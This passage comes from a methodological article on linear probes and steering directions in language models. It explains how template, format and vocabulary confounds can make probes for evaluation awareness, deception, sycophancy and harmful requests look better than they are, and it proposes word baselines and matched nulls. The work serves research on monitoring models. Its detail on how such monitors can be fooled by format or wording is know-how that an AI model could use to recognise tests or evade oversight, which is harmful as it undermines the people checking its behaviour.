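The labels are open to dispute because, once DeepSeek-V3 has turned a user's request into a four-option question, the text no longer shows that it came from a user. A person would probably guess that it was a test, and the standard probe's 94.5 per cent would reflect the same inference. The result shows that the probe depends on format, but this is a mistake only if evaluation awareness excludes inferring a test from its format.

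In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) had six models classify prompts as evaluation or deployment and explain their reasoning. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, more than 90 per cent of the reasons concerned formatting or artificial details such as invented websites. In models with around 12 billion parameters, the share fell to about 60 per cent, and more of the reasons concerned known benchmarks or the purpose of the prompt. Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that a model's stated reasons may not match its computation. Half of their prompts also came from GSM8K and real chats, where format does distinguish evaluation from deployment.

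A separate experiment used a language model to replace wording associated with evaluation with wording associated with deployment. On 200 prompts that models had confidently called evaluations, this reversed the judgement in 48 per cent of cases on average, with 59.5 per cent in Phi-3 Mini, the most affected model, and 39 per cent in Llama-3 8B. Wording clearly influenced the judgements, but about half did not change.

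### Earlier claims and a later reply

Devbunova's criticism applies only partly to the best-known earlier result. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) concluded that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct represents the difference between testing and deployment. They built their preferred probe from about 200 questions, such as whether the model was aware of undergoing an evaluation, rather than from benchmark questions and chats. The probe is the difference between the mean activations at the letters for "Yes" and "No". They balanced the letters, but in their example "Yes" is also the answer that indicates testing, and Luo and colleagues' sycophancy data has the same weakness.

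The probe had an AUROC of 0.816 on the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which contains prompts from tests and from ordinary use. Prompt length alone scored 0.584, the number of special characters 0.598 and random probes 0.517. These baselines make it unlikely that the probe detects only very simple formatting differences. However, Nguyen and colleagues chose the layer by its AUROC on the same dataset and compared the probe with random probes at that layer only, so the random probes did not benefit from the search over layers.

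The probe also separated several benchmarks from real user prompts well, but format and context again vary together in these comparisons. Prompts that it classified as tests often had more structure, and it misclassified users' maths questions that looked like benchmark problems. Nguyen and colleagues found that it classified as tests 100 per cent of prompts about insider trading, 94 per cent about deliberate underperformance and 81 per cent about role-playing, and inferred that safety evaluations look artificial to models. Without rewritten versions of those prompts, the percentages cannot show whether the probe reacted to the artificial situations or to the layout.

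A test can be confounded even when the training contrast is clean. The training prompt pairs in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* differ only in their framing, and the resulting directions had an AUROC above 0.7 at their best layers in six models. But the test compared real chats with MASK, an honesty benchmark, and the two differ in source and format as well as context.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is a partial reply to Devbunova. It gave the crossed prompts to 32 models and asked for the models' own judgements. The best AUROC was 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.644 on ordinary transcripts to 0.491 on the crossed prompts, and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct fell from 0.676 to 0.508. Both correctly identified more than 90 per cent of the evaluation prompts in benchmark format but almost none of the deployment prompts in that format.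 The models' answers depended on format in much the same way as Devbunova's standard probe did.

Nayan and colleagues argue that the models nevertheless represent context internally. They trained a probe on original SAD prompts and tested it on reworded versions of other SAD prompts. Its AUROC stayed at or above 0.98, while the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's own answers fell from 0.575 to 0.338. This shows that the probe can still work when rewording makes the model's answers less accurate. It doesn't show that the probe detects context independently of source, because the training and test prompts both came from SAD and rewording a prompt keeps its topic. Probes built from other data with Nguyen and colleagues' method reached at most 0.86 on SAD. Testing the SAD probe on Devbunova's four cells would be more informative, although the doubts about the MuTual cell would remain.

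### Truth directions under different prompts

A direction can also depend on its template even when both classes have identical wording around the part that varies. The template then cancels in the difference between the classes, but the model may represent the concept differently in different templates.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes in four Llama and Gemma models on true and false statements, presented either alone or between the question "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". The statements covered simple facts about cities, counts of cities in a country, and arithmetic with one to three operations.

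In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes from the two prompts had low cosine similarity in early and middle layers. For simple facts, they were almost perpendicular. For arithmetic and counting, the similarity rose in the last layers. Probes from differently worded instructions had high cosine similarity with each other, so noise in the probe weights probably doesn't explain the low values.

The drop in accuracy on transfer did not follow the cosine closely. Arithmetic probes trained on bare statements lost only some accuracy when the instruction was present. Their largest drop was at layer 12, where the probe for one operation had an AUROC of only about 0.65 even when the prompt did not change. The drop was large at some layers for simple facts and at all layers for counting.

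Adding an instruction to the prompt also improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. At layer 25, a probe trained on arithmetic with one operation had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts when neither set had an instruction, and 1.0 when both did. A probe trained on arithmetic with two operations transferred weakly without instructions but reached 0.96 with them. A researcher who tested only bare statements would underestimate how much the model shares between arithmetic and factual truth when given instructions.

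Poulis and colleagues attribute the change in geometry to the instruction, but their controls suggest that part of it comes from reading the activation where the model is about to answer. When they kept the question and removed "Answer:", the probes were highly aligned with those from bare statements. When they replaced the question with the nonsense phrase "Green table running bright" and kept "Answer:", the cosines with the bare-statement probes were still low in most layers, though not as low as with the real question. The improvement in transfer seems to depend on the instruction, since the nonsense phrase did not reproduce it. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference.

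### Does the cosine predict transfer between templates?

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested function vectors across templates. Function vectors are steering directions for tasks such as giving a word's opposite or plural. Each vector was the average activation on 15 prompts with worked examples minus the average on 15 prompts without them. There were 12 tasks with eight templates each, and no two tasks shared a template. Nadaf took the vector from one template and added it in another, which gives 56 ordered pairs per task and 4,032 across all 12 tasks and six models.

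Most vectors that worked in their own template also worked in others. The table shows accuracy for some tasks in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Same template | Other templates |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Plural | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Past tense | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| English to Spanish | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Capital of a country | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Synonym | 0.36 | 0.32 |

The cosine between two templates' vectors barely predicted how well one vector worked in the other's template, with correlations between cosine and accuracy of −0.20 to 0.13 across the six models. The task alone explained 40 to 58 per cent of the variation in accuracy, and adding the cosine explained at most 1.1 percentage points more. An earlier study of three tasks had found a correlation of −0.57, which seems to have been due to its small selection of tasks. The vector's accuracy in its own template was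 a much better predictor, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93.

The analysis may understate how well the cosine predicts steering at a single layer, because it appears to pool layers. The published p-values are consistent with about 10,700 observations for a 32-layer model and 14,100 for a 42-layer model, the totals expected if Nadaf counted each of the 672 pairs at every second layer. The vectors steered best in early layers. If late-layer vectors had high cosines but little effect, including them would hide a relation within the early layers.

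Nadaf also reports many cases with a cosine above 0.80 and a transfer accuracy below 0.40. Some of these are weak evidence about templates, because the synonym vectors averaged only 0.36 accuracy in their own templates. Most of their transfers would therefore fall below 0.40 whatever the cosine.

Successful transfer also doesn't prove that the vectors represent the tasks independently of wording. Every template already named or described its task, as in "The opposite of [word] is", so a vector that only made short, direct answers more likely could raise accuracy in all eight. Adding the vector for opposites to prompts about plurals would test this explanation, because a task-specific vector should not help there.

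### When failure hides a general direction

A model may represent a concept even if a probe for it fails on a new template. Suppose that benchmark format shifts activations by six noise standard deviations and evaluation context shifts them by two, in a perpendicular direction. A difference-of-means probe trained on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, with the threshold halfway between the class means, would label 99.4 per cent of benchmark-format deployment prompts as evaluation, but only 0.6 per cent of conversational evaluation prompts. These rates are close to Devbunova's 94.5 and 0 per cent. Yet a direction computed from all four combinations of format and context would distinguish the contexts with an AUROC of 0.92. Devbunova claims only that the standard training method fails to isolate evaluation awareness, not that models lack it.

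Percentages at a fixed threshold overstate the failure. In the same example, the confounded direction would still separate evaluation from deployment within the conversational format with an AUROC of 0.67. Researchers who test across templates should therefore report the AUROC within each template as well as the share of prompts on each side of the original threshold.

The truth experiments contain a real example of a hidden general direction. A statement such as "The city of Paris is in France" is true exactly when the city and country match, while a negated statement such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true when they don't. Poulis and colleagues found that at layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements almost always scored false negated statements above true ones, giving an AUROC near 0. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe transferred well to negated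 statements.

Let g be the part of the true–false difference that is the same in affirmative and negated statements, and p the part that reverses under negation. The affirmative direction is g + p and the negated one is g − p, so p acts like a template that switches classes between two datasets. Their dot product is |g|² − |p|², so when p is longer than g, a probe trained on affirmative statements reverses its classifications on negated ones, even though g is present. At layer 7, p explained about 38 per cent of the variance related to truth and g about 10 per cent. At layer 12 each explained about 33 per cent, and by layer 16 g explained more than p. Training on both kinds of statement cancels p and leaves g. Ying and colleagues also trained jointly on several truth datasets and found a direction that worked across all of them.

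But a good fit to the training templates is no evidence that a jointly trained probe found a general concept. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can give any chosen labels to the averages of four datasets, as long as those averages don't lie in a common plane. To get such evidence, a researcher would have to train on several templates and sources, with every value of the concept appearing in each, then test on templates and sources that weren't used in training. If the probe fails there too, the concept may still be present in a form that a linear probe can't read, or there may have been too few training templates to reveal it.

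## Tests of how much the words alone explain

A direction can work in every template and still track only vocabulary. If deceptive texts use "secretly" and "pretend" more often than honest ones, a probe that detects those words will transfer to any template where they recur. Choosing a later layer doesn't help much, since Rizwan and colleagues found that wording affects activations throughout the network. Researchers therefore need to measure how much of a score the words alone could produce.

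### A classifier that doesn't use the model

The simplest test trains a classifier to do the probe's task from the text alone. The researcher represents each text by its word counts, usually with a weighting called TF-IDF that gives rare words more influence than common ones, and fits a logistic regression with one weight per word. The classifier and the probe must use the same training and test texts. The researcher then reports the probe's gain, which is its AUROC minus the word classifier's.

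Suppose the invented team trained a word-count classifier on its deception data and tested it on its sycophancy data. The role-play instruction would separate the classes, so the classifier would probably score close to 1, higher than the probe's 0.93.

A probe can appear to outperform a word classifier only because it was trained on more labelled texts. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), Lee and Kondor trained word classifiers to detect toxic text. The AUROC was 0.836 with 500 labelled texts and 0.904 with about 5,000, so training the word classifier on only 500 would overstate the probe's advantage by about 0.07. They also found that how much activations add beyond words depends on the concept. Classifiers using words alone reached 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreaking (attempts to get round a model's safety training). On sentiment they reached 0.83, compared with 0.97 from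 activations, because phrases such as "not bad" reverse the meaning of their words.

A classifier trained on word counts is also at a disadvantage because it can't use words missing from its training texts. If "strangle" never occurs in them, the classifier has no weight for it, but a probe can treat it like "choke" because the two words have similar vectors in the model. A stricter baseline trains a classifier on the average of a text's input embeddings, the vectors in the model's lookup table for each token. This classifier can use the similarities between words that the embeddings encode, but not word order. A probe that beats both baselines uses information beyond vocabulary, though that information could be grammar or layout rather than the concept.

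### Probes for harmful requests

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared how well probes and word classifiers detect harmful requests in *False Sense of Security*. They combined public datasets of harmful prompts with datasets of ordinary questions and instructions. On held-out prompts from the same datasets, the probes were more than 98 per cent accurate. A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only the frequencies of words and short word sequences, scored between 84 and 100 per cent, mostly above 95. Even a probe on the first layer, where the model has done little processing, was 94 to 98 per cent accurate in the three models they tested this way.

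Those scores leave almost no room for improvement. If words alone give 95 per cent accuracy, a perfect harm detector can score only 5 points higher. The tie shows that the datasets can't separate a harm detector from a vocabulary detector, but it doesn't show which one the probe is.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content in harmful prompts with something harmless while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63 to 92 per cent of these prompts as harmful, so they must have relied heavily on something other than the dangerous words, such as the phrasing of the request. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes correctly classified 83 to 100 per cent of the prompts as benign.

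Rephrasing may have helped simply by making the prompts unfamiliar, which weakens that recovery as evidence. These probes tended to classify any unfamiliar prompt as benign. They detected between 0 and 43 per cent of the harmful prompts in two datasets outside their training data.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used XSTest, a dataset in which alarming words are a poor guide to whether a prompt is unsafe. It contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that share their vocabulary, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and the same question about a person. Tsatsos merged the prompt types into eight groups, trained text classifiers on seven and tested them on the eighth. The best classifier used sequences of three to five characters and had an AUROC of 0.728. A classifier using single words reached 0.679, and one using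 prompt length reached 0.508.

Tsatsos then trained the probes and text classifiers on all of XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench, which has 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The text classifier's AUROC there was 0.640.

| Model | Probe AUROC, XSTest | Gain over text | Probe AUROC, OR-Bench | Gain over text | Benign OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.149 | 0.747 | 0.107 | 29% |
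| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.179 | 0.669 | 0.029 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.171 | 0.702 | 0.062 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.203 | 0.840 | 0.200 | 29% |

On XSTest, the probes clearly use more information than the text classifier does. Some of the gain may come from information about which words are similar, since the alarming words in a held-out group may not appear in the text classifier's training data. An input-embedding baseline would measure that part, but Tsatsos tested only text features. On OR-Bench, the gain almost disappears for Llama. The two classifiers' confidence intervals overlap there, but this doesn't settle whether the gain is real, because both classifiers scored the same prompts. Resampling the prompts and computing the difference each time would give a confidence interval for the gain itself.

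The choice of negatives matters as much as the choice of model. When Tsatsos replaced the alarming but benign prompts with ordinary instructions, such as a request for health tips, every probe scored between 0.944 and 0.998. Using only those negatives would have made all four probes look like excellent harm detectors.

The words alone do not always explain a probe's performance. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained a probe and a TF-IDF classifier, which uses only word frequencies, on the same synthetic data. The TF-IDF classifier did significantly worse than the probe on the evaluation datasets.

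### Random labels for words

A word classifier measures how well vocabulary predicts the label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, instead measured how easily a probe could memorise an arbitrary label for each word. Their main example was labelling each word with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo.

The control task assigns a random tag to each distinct word and uses it for every occurrence of that word, so "run" might be tagged as an adjective everywhere. The same kind of probe is trained on these tags and tested on new sentences. Since the tags have nothing to do with grammar, the probe can succeed only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

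| Probe | Activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | ELMo, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

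Accuracy on the real task varies by one point across the table, while selectivity varies by almost 27 points. A probe with high selectivity learned the real labels much better than it could have learned arbitrary labels for words. If selectivity is low, memorising words could have produced the result, but this doesn't show that it did. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on ELMo's first layer are more accurate than probes on its second only because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

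High selectivity doesn't rule out a lexical leak. Suppose every deceptive text contains "lied" and no honest text does. A linear probe can then separate them by detecting that one word, whereas the control task requires it to learn separate labels for thousands of words. The probe would have high selectivity even though it relies only on that word.

Later work disputed what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that giving each word a fixed tag is unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb, and that the task rewards pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the activations came from a random model, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring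 how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations, and reports that this does not require tuning the probe's settings.

Researchers still use the original form for word-level tasks, as in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes a looser version that assigns random labels to inputs. This version can be useless for concepts with one label per text. If each text's label is a coin flip, nothing the probe learns can help with new texts, so control accuracy on held-out data averages 50 per cent for any probe, and selectivity is just accuracy on the real task minus 50 percentage points.

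The random labels have to be assigned to something that recurs in both the training and test texts. For a deception dataset with forty topics, the researcher could flip a coin to choose one label for all the texts on each topic, then test the probe on new texts about the same topics. High accuracy on this control would show that the probe can recognise topics and memorise their labels.

Tsatsos adapted the idea to directions. Distillation, here training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, turned the direction for unsafe requests by 30 to 35 degrees. Tsatsos compared this with 38 directions made from labels unrelated to safety: the 35 ways of dividing the eight prompt groups into two sets of four, and three surface features such as prompt length. Most of these directions turned about as far, and the one for length turned further in every model, so the rotation was not specific to how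 the models represent harm.

### Splitting the test by word

Researchers can also leave the probe unchanged and compute its AUROC separately on test texts with and without words that strongly predict the concept. They should choose these words before seeing the probe's scores, for instance by taking the words with the largest weights in a word classifier.

A probe can score well overall while relying entirely on one word. Suppose a probe detects only the word "secretly", which appears in 80 per cent of positives and no negatives. It ranks those positives above every negative and the remaining positives at chance, so its AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. On texts without the word, its AUROC is 0.5. If a probe's AUROC stays high on those texts, it doesn't need the word. A fall is harder to interpret, because positives without any telling words may also be weaker examples of the concept.

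Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, applied this kind of split in studying whether a model settles on an answer before reasoning about it. Jo told Qwen3-8B that the car wash was 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash a car. Driving is the only sensible answer, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses. Jo then took activations from five points before the recommendation in each of 22 responses. From these, an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations, predicted whether Qwen3-8B would answer "walk" or "drive".

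The oracle gave "walk" in 66 of the 110 readings, compared with 4 of 23 on unrelated texts about topics such as philosophy and recipes. But the model's reasoning used the word "walk" often, so the oracle might simply have been detecting the word. Jo therefore split the readings by whether the word appeared in the five tokens that supplied the activations (the span) and whether it appeared within 25 tokens on either side (the context).

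| Words present | Readings | Oracle gave "walk" |
|---|---|---|
| Span contains "walk" | 8 | 2 |
| Span does not contain "walk" | 102 | 64 |
| Context contains only "walk" | 13 | 12 |
| Context contains both words | 89 | 52 |
| Context contains only "drive" or neither word | 8 | 2 |

The last row follows from the others by subtraction. The oracle wasn't just repeating a word in front of it, since 64 of its 66 "walk" readings came from spans without that word. It gave a "walk" reading for 2 of the 8 spans that contained the word, compared with 63 per cent of the other spans, but 8 spans are too few to show that the word makes the reading less likely. The 95 per cent confidence interval for 2 out of 8 runs from 3 to 65 per cent, which includes 63 per cent.

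The results by context are less reassuring. Where only "walk" occurred nearby, the oracle gave "walk" in 12 of 13 readings, with a confidence interval of 64 to nearly 100 per cent. Where only "drive" occurred, it gave "drive" in 3 of 6, which is compatible with almost any rate. Both intervals are too narrow, because readings from the same response aren't independent. The contexts without "walk" are the most informative, but there are only eight. The oracle gave "walk" in two of them, which is indistinguishable from its rate on unrelated texts.

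Jo acknowledges that individual readings can't be interpreted when the context contains only one of the words, and relies on contexts with both. Because readings from the same response may not be independent, Jo took the majority reading for each response. It was "walk" in 15 of 22 responses, compared with 1 of 8 unrelated texts (p = 0.01). It was also "walk" in all six responses that eventually recommended driving. This is evidence against simple copying, but the unrelated texts are a poor match for reasoning about transport. A context that contains both words may also mention "walk" five times and "drive" once. Passages that discuss both options equally often without favouring either would be a closer comparison.

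### Filtering the contrast set

The remaining option is to remove words that give away the concept before computing the direction. If the new direction still works, it didn't need those words. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) automated this in *AutoLexSteer* for steering between related words, for example to make a model write "bank" where it would have written "treasury". Each prompt asks the model to guess a word from a list of clues. The positive list might be "money, finance, teller, account" and the negative list "money, finance, bonds, reserve". The steering direction is a difference of means at the last token.

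GPT-4o writes 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words. The researchers found six kinds of fault in them:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct leakage | "bank" as a clue for "bank" |
| Morphological leakage | "teaching" as a clue for "teacher" |
| Words too close in meaning | "belief" contrasted with "trust" |
| Wrong domain | Railway clues in a contrast between "airport" and "harbor" |
| Clues too generic | "thing", "place", "system" |
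| Style mismatch | Nouns in one list, definitions in the other |

The lexical filter rejects a pair if any clue is one of the two words, a form or near-synonym of either, or a generic placeholder. It also rejects a pair if the lists differ in length by more than two tokens. GPT-4o then checks the remaining pairs for faults such as leakage and imbalance. A third filter keeps only pairs that a linear probe can separate with an AUROC of at least 0.70, and a fourth merges near-duplicates. About 130 of the 500 pairs remain.

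The researchers measured each filter's contribution by removing one filter at a time and steering Llama-3.1-8B towards 15 words. GPT-4o scored the shift towards the intended word on a scale from 0 to 2, both where that word would fit and in unrelated sentences, where the score should stay low.

| Filters | Score where the word fits | Score in unrelated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 1.28 | 0.18 |
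| Without lexical filter | 1.18 | 0.23 |
| Without GPT-4o check | 1.11 | 0.25 |
| Without separability filter | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| Without duplicate filter | 1.26 | 0.19 |

Removing the lexical filter lowered the first score by 8 per cent. This probably understates the effect of leakage, because the GPT-4o check still caught some leaks. The separability filter had the largest effect, but it does not protect against leakage, since a leaked answer makes two lists easier to separate.

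The ablation measures how well the directions steer, not how much they depend on specific words. Even after filtering, "teller" belongs in the positive lists and "bonds" in the negative ones, so a word classifier could still tell the lists apart. That is acceptable for steering between words, but it would not support a claim that a direction represents a concept independently of vocabulary.

### When words are evidence for the concept

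The model may still represent the concept even if a word baseline matches the probe. Words such as "bomb" are evidence of harm, and a model that represented harm perfectly would respond to them too. Two classifiers can also have the same AUROC but make different mistakes, so it is worth testing the probe on pairs of texts that the word classifier scores equally.

Wang and colleagues asked three models directly whether prompts were harmful, and the models were 96.5 to 100 per cent accurate. The researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this understanding. They may be right, but they asked about the original prompts, on which word counts also do well. Asking about the versions with harmless content would have tested understanding better.

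Removing words can also remove the concept. If deleting "bomb" makes a request harmless, a harmfulness probe that stops responding may be working correctly. Wang, Cowley and colleagues had the same problem when they extended their method from words to behaviours. Their check for near-synonyms deleted legitimate clues, such as "truthful" for "honest", so they switched it off.

Balancing the words avoids this loss. Take a report about a door:

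| Text | Report |
|---|---|
| The door was open. She said it was locked. | False |
| The door was locked. She said it was open. | False |
| The door was open. She said it was open. | True |
| The door was locked. She said it was locked. | True |

"Open" and "locked" each occur twice in the false reports and twice in the true ones. A linear classifier scores each false report exactly halfway between the two true ones, whatever weights it gives the two words, so its AUROC is 0.5. A probe that separates true from false reports here has to use the relation between the two sentences.

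## Applying both checks to one result

Held-out templates, crossed designs and word baselines test what the prompts have in common, while chance baselines test how unevenly the model's activations are spread. A result can pass one kind of check and still have a fault that only the other would detect.

### What each check misses

Comparing against random vectors with the same covariance as a model's activations would not control for the role-play instruction, even if the invented team estimated the covariance on its own prompts. Half of those prompts begin with the instruction, so activations would vary along its effect, t, and random draws would tend to have larger components along t or −t. Both signs are equally likely, so the cosines of random pairs would spread more widely but still average zero. The team's deception and sycophancy directions both contain +t, which shifts their expected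 cosine above zero.

Uneven activations can also inflate similarity when the prompts are clean. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of synonyms that look nothing alike, so shared wording could not explain a high similarity. The researchers first averaged activations over all tokens, but a single token near the start dominated the average. As a result, nearly every pair of words, including random pairs, had a cosine of about 1.000. They then excluded that token and tested the remaining similarities against a permutation null.

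A result can also pass both checks and still have another explanation. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, filled sentence patterns with random words, as in "She traded her the epicenter". In RoBERTa, the verb's activation in this pattern was closer to that of "gave" than to those of "made", "put" or "took", which suggests that the pattern itself conveys giving. The random words ruled out most effects of vocabulary, and standardising the coordinates made little difference. But "gave" usually occurs in the same pattern, so its activation may reflect the grammar as well as the meaning, a question Li left open.

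### The template-matched null

A template-matched null shows what cosines the team's recipe produces when the concepts are unrelated. To build one, the team picks forty contrasts unrelated to deception or sycophancy, such as formal versus informal or metal versus wood. For each contrast, the team puts the role-play instruction before the positive texts but not the negative ones, then takes the difference of means. The cosines between these forty directions and the sycophancy direction form the null.

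The rest of the method must match too. Using fewer texts adds noise, which lowers cosines, so the number of texts must be the same. If the original directions share a reference set, the unrelated ones must use it too. For example, *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) subtracts the average activation of the same 100 words from each concept's activation. Noise in that average adds only about 0.01 to the cosine of two unrelated concepts. However, if the concepts are mostly names, like "Jupiter", and the 100 words are mostly common nouns, every direction will include the difference between names and common nouns.

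The layer matters because a concept's direction changes with depth. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compared steering directions with their versions at other layers. For all but one type of direction, the absolute cosine was about 0.5 two layers away and near the level of random directions eight layers away. A null that mixed layers would therefore be too low. If the team searched for its best layer, it has to repeat the search for each unrelated concept.

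Measuring neurons on the same data used to select them can greatly overstate their selectivity. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* picked the neurons most selective for particular concepts. In one representative model, their selectivity was about 6 standard deviations on the data used to pick them and about 2 on new data. Several concepts then fell below a null made from pseudo-concepts.

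*SHIFT* (2026), a study of image generators, shows that a real but unrelated concept can score far above a random baseline. The direction for nudity had an average cosine of 0.709 between two versions of the same model, compared with 0.251 for a different concept and 0.000 ± 0.018 for random directions. That puts the different concept 14 standard deviations above the random baseline. The match at 0.709 still looks convincing, but 0.251 is a more useful comparison than the random baseline. Because 0.251 is a single figure with no spread, it can't be used to calculate a p-value.

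### A cosine of 0.45 that fails

Suppose the invented team's model has an effective dimension of 100, and the forty cosines in its template-matched null have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.08.

| Null | Mean | Standard deviation | Distance of 0.45 from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0 | 0.016 | 29 standard deviations |
| Covariance-matched | 0 | 0.10 | 4.5 standard deviations |
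| Template-matched | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.6 standard deviations |

If the null is roughly normal, about eleven of the forty unrelated concepts score at least 0.45, so p is 12/41, or 0.29.

The template-offset algebra gives an estimate of how similar the concepts are without the instruction. Let s be the instruction's share of a direction's squared length, and c the cosine between the concepts themselves. If all the concepts have effects of equal length, perpendicular to the instruction's effect, then

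observed cosine = s + (1 − s)c.

For unrelated concepts, c averages zero, so the mean of the null gives s = 0.40. The team's result then gives c = (0.45 − 0.40)/0.60, or about 0.08.

To get a second estimate with crossed templates, the team collects deceptive and honest answers both with and without the instruction, does the same for sycophancy, and recomputes both directions with the same number of answers in each cell. The instruction's offset then cancels, so the new cosine should be about 0.08, or 0.8 standard deviations from zero under the covariance-matched null. A much higher value, such as 0.30, would mean one of the assumptions was wrong. For instance, the instruction might change how the model represents deception instead of adding a fixed offset.

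Rewording the instruction would not substitute for removing it, because differently worded instructions can produce similar directions, as they did for truth in Poulis and colleagues' experiments.

This result would have passed a weaker comparison. *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026), which studies models that control robots, compared directions for the same concept under different templates with directions for different concepts under the same template. The same-concept pairs had much higher cosines. This is good evidence that the concept affects the directions more than the template does, but it doesn't show that the template's effect is small. If the templates' effects are unrelated to each other, the cosine is 1 − s for same-concept pairs and s for same-template pairs. The invented team would pass with cosines of 0.60 and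 0.40, although the instruction accounts for nearly all of its result.

### A cosine of 0.45 that survives

A second invented team studies the same two concepts in another model, also with 4,096 dimensions and an effective dimension of 100. The team also finds a cosine of 0.45. Its positive prompts all begin with "Answer in one sentence", which affects the activations much less than the role-play instruction does. The template-matched null has a mean of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.10.

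| Measurement | Role-play study | One-sentence study |
|---|---|---|
| Original cosine | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Distance from template-matched mean | 0.6 standard deviations | 3.6 standard deviations |
| Cosine after crossing | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Distance from zero after crossing | 0.8 standard deviations | 4.0 standard deviations |

The algebra predicts a concept cosine of (0.45 − 0.09)/0.91, or 0.40, and crossing the templates confirms it. The second team has good evidence, at least for this template, that its model represents deception and sycophancy in related ways.

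The chance baseline is still necessary after crossing. In a model with an effective dimension of 10, random cosines would have a standard deviation of about 0.32, so the same cosine of 0.40 would be only 1.3 standard deviations from zero.

### The same two studies on transfer

Both teams also report that a deception probe scores an AUROC of 0.93 on the sycophancy data. The table shows the results further tests would give if the noise within each class were equal along the effects of the concepts and the instruction. The word-classifier scores are invented, and the other results follow from the cosines above.

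| Test on sycophancy data | Role-play study | One-sentence study |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe, original data | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Typical direction for an unrelated concept, same instruction, original data | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Word classifier, original data | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Original probe, data without the instruction | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Probe retrained on crossed data, data without the instruction | 0.58 | 0.89 |
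| Word classifier retrained on crossed data, data without the instruction | 0.56 | 0.64 |

In the role-play study, a direction for metal versus wood would detect sycophancy almost as well as the deception probe does, as long as its positive texts contained the instruction.

The word classifier scores 0.99 in both studies because every positive text contains a fixed phrase, even if that phrase barely affects the activations. Its score is a useful baseline for the probe only after retraining on crossed data, where the phrase is equally common in both classes. Without retraining, the classifier would still rely on that phrase, and its score would be too low a baseline. The retrained probe scores higher than the retrained word classifier by 0.02 in the role-play study and by 0.25 in the one-sentence study.

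The texts without the instruction must still be real examples of sycophancy.

### Which checks a claim needs

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which standard methods appeared to show a dead fish responding to social situations. It warns against claiming something other than what was measured, such as concluding that a network computes a concept because the concept is decodable. The right null and the right leak control both depend on the claim being tested.

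| Claim | Null | Leak control |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity: the model represents two concepts in related ways | Cosines of unrelated concepts with the same templates | Directions recomputed from crossed templates |
| Detection: the direction identifies texts with the concept | AUROCs of directions from shuffled labels, with the same search over layers | Word classifier on the same texts, and AUROC within each template |
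| Transfer: the direction works on other data | AUROCs of unrelated concepts' directions on the same target data | Target data without the template, and a word classifier trained on the same source |
| Causation: the direction changes behaviour | Effects of unrelated concepts' directions, matched for disturbance to neutral text | Steering with the template's own direction, and balanced answer words |

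Cosine similarity can't replace the test for causation. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared steering vectors made for the same prompt cue on different question datasets. In Qwen-3.5 9B, the cosines between these vectors ranged from 0.30 to 0.64, but steering with them had no effect on behaviour.

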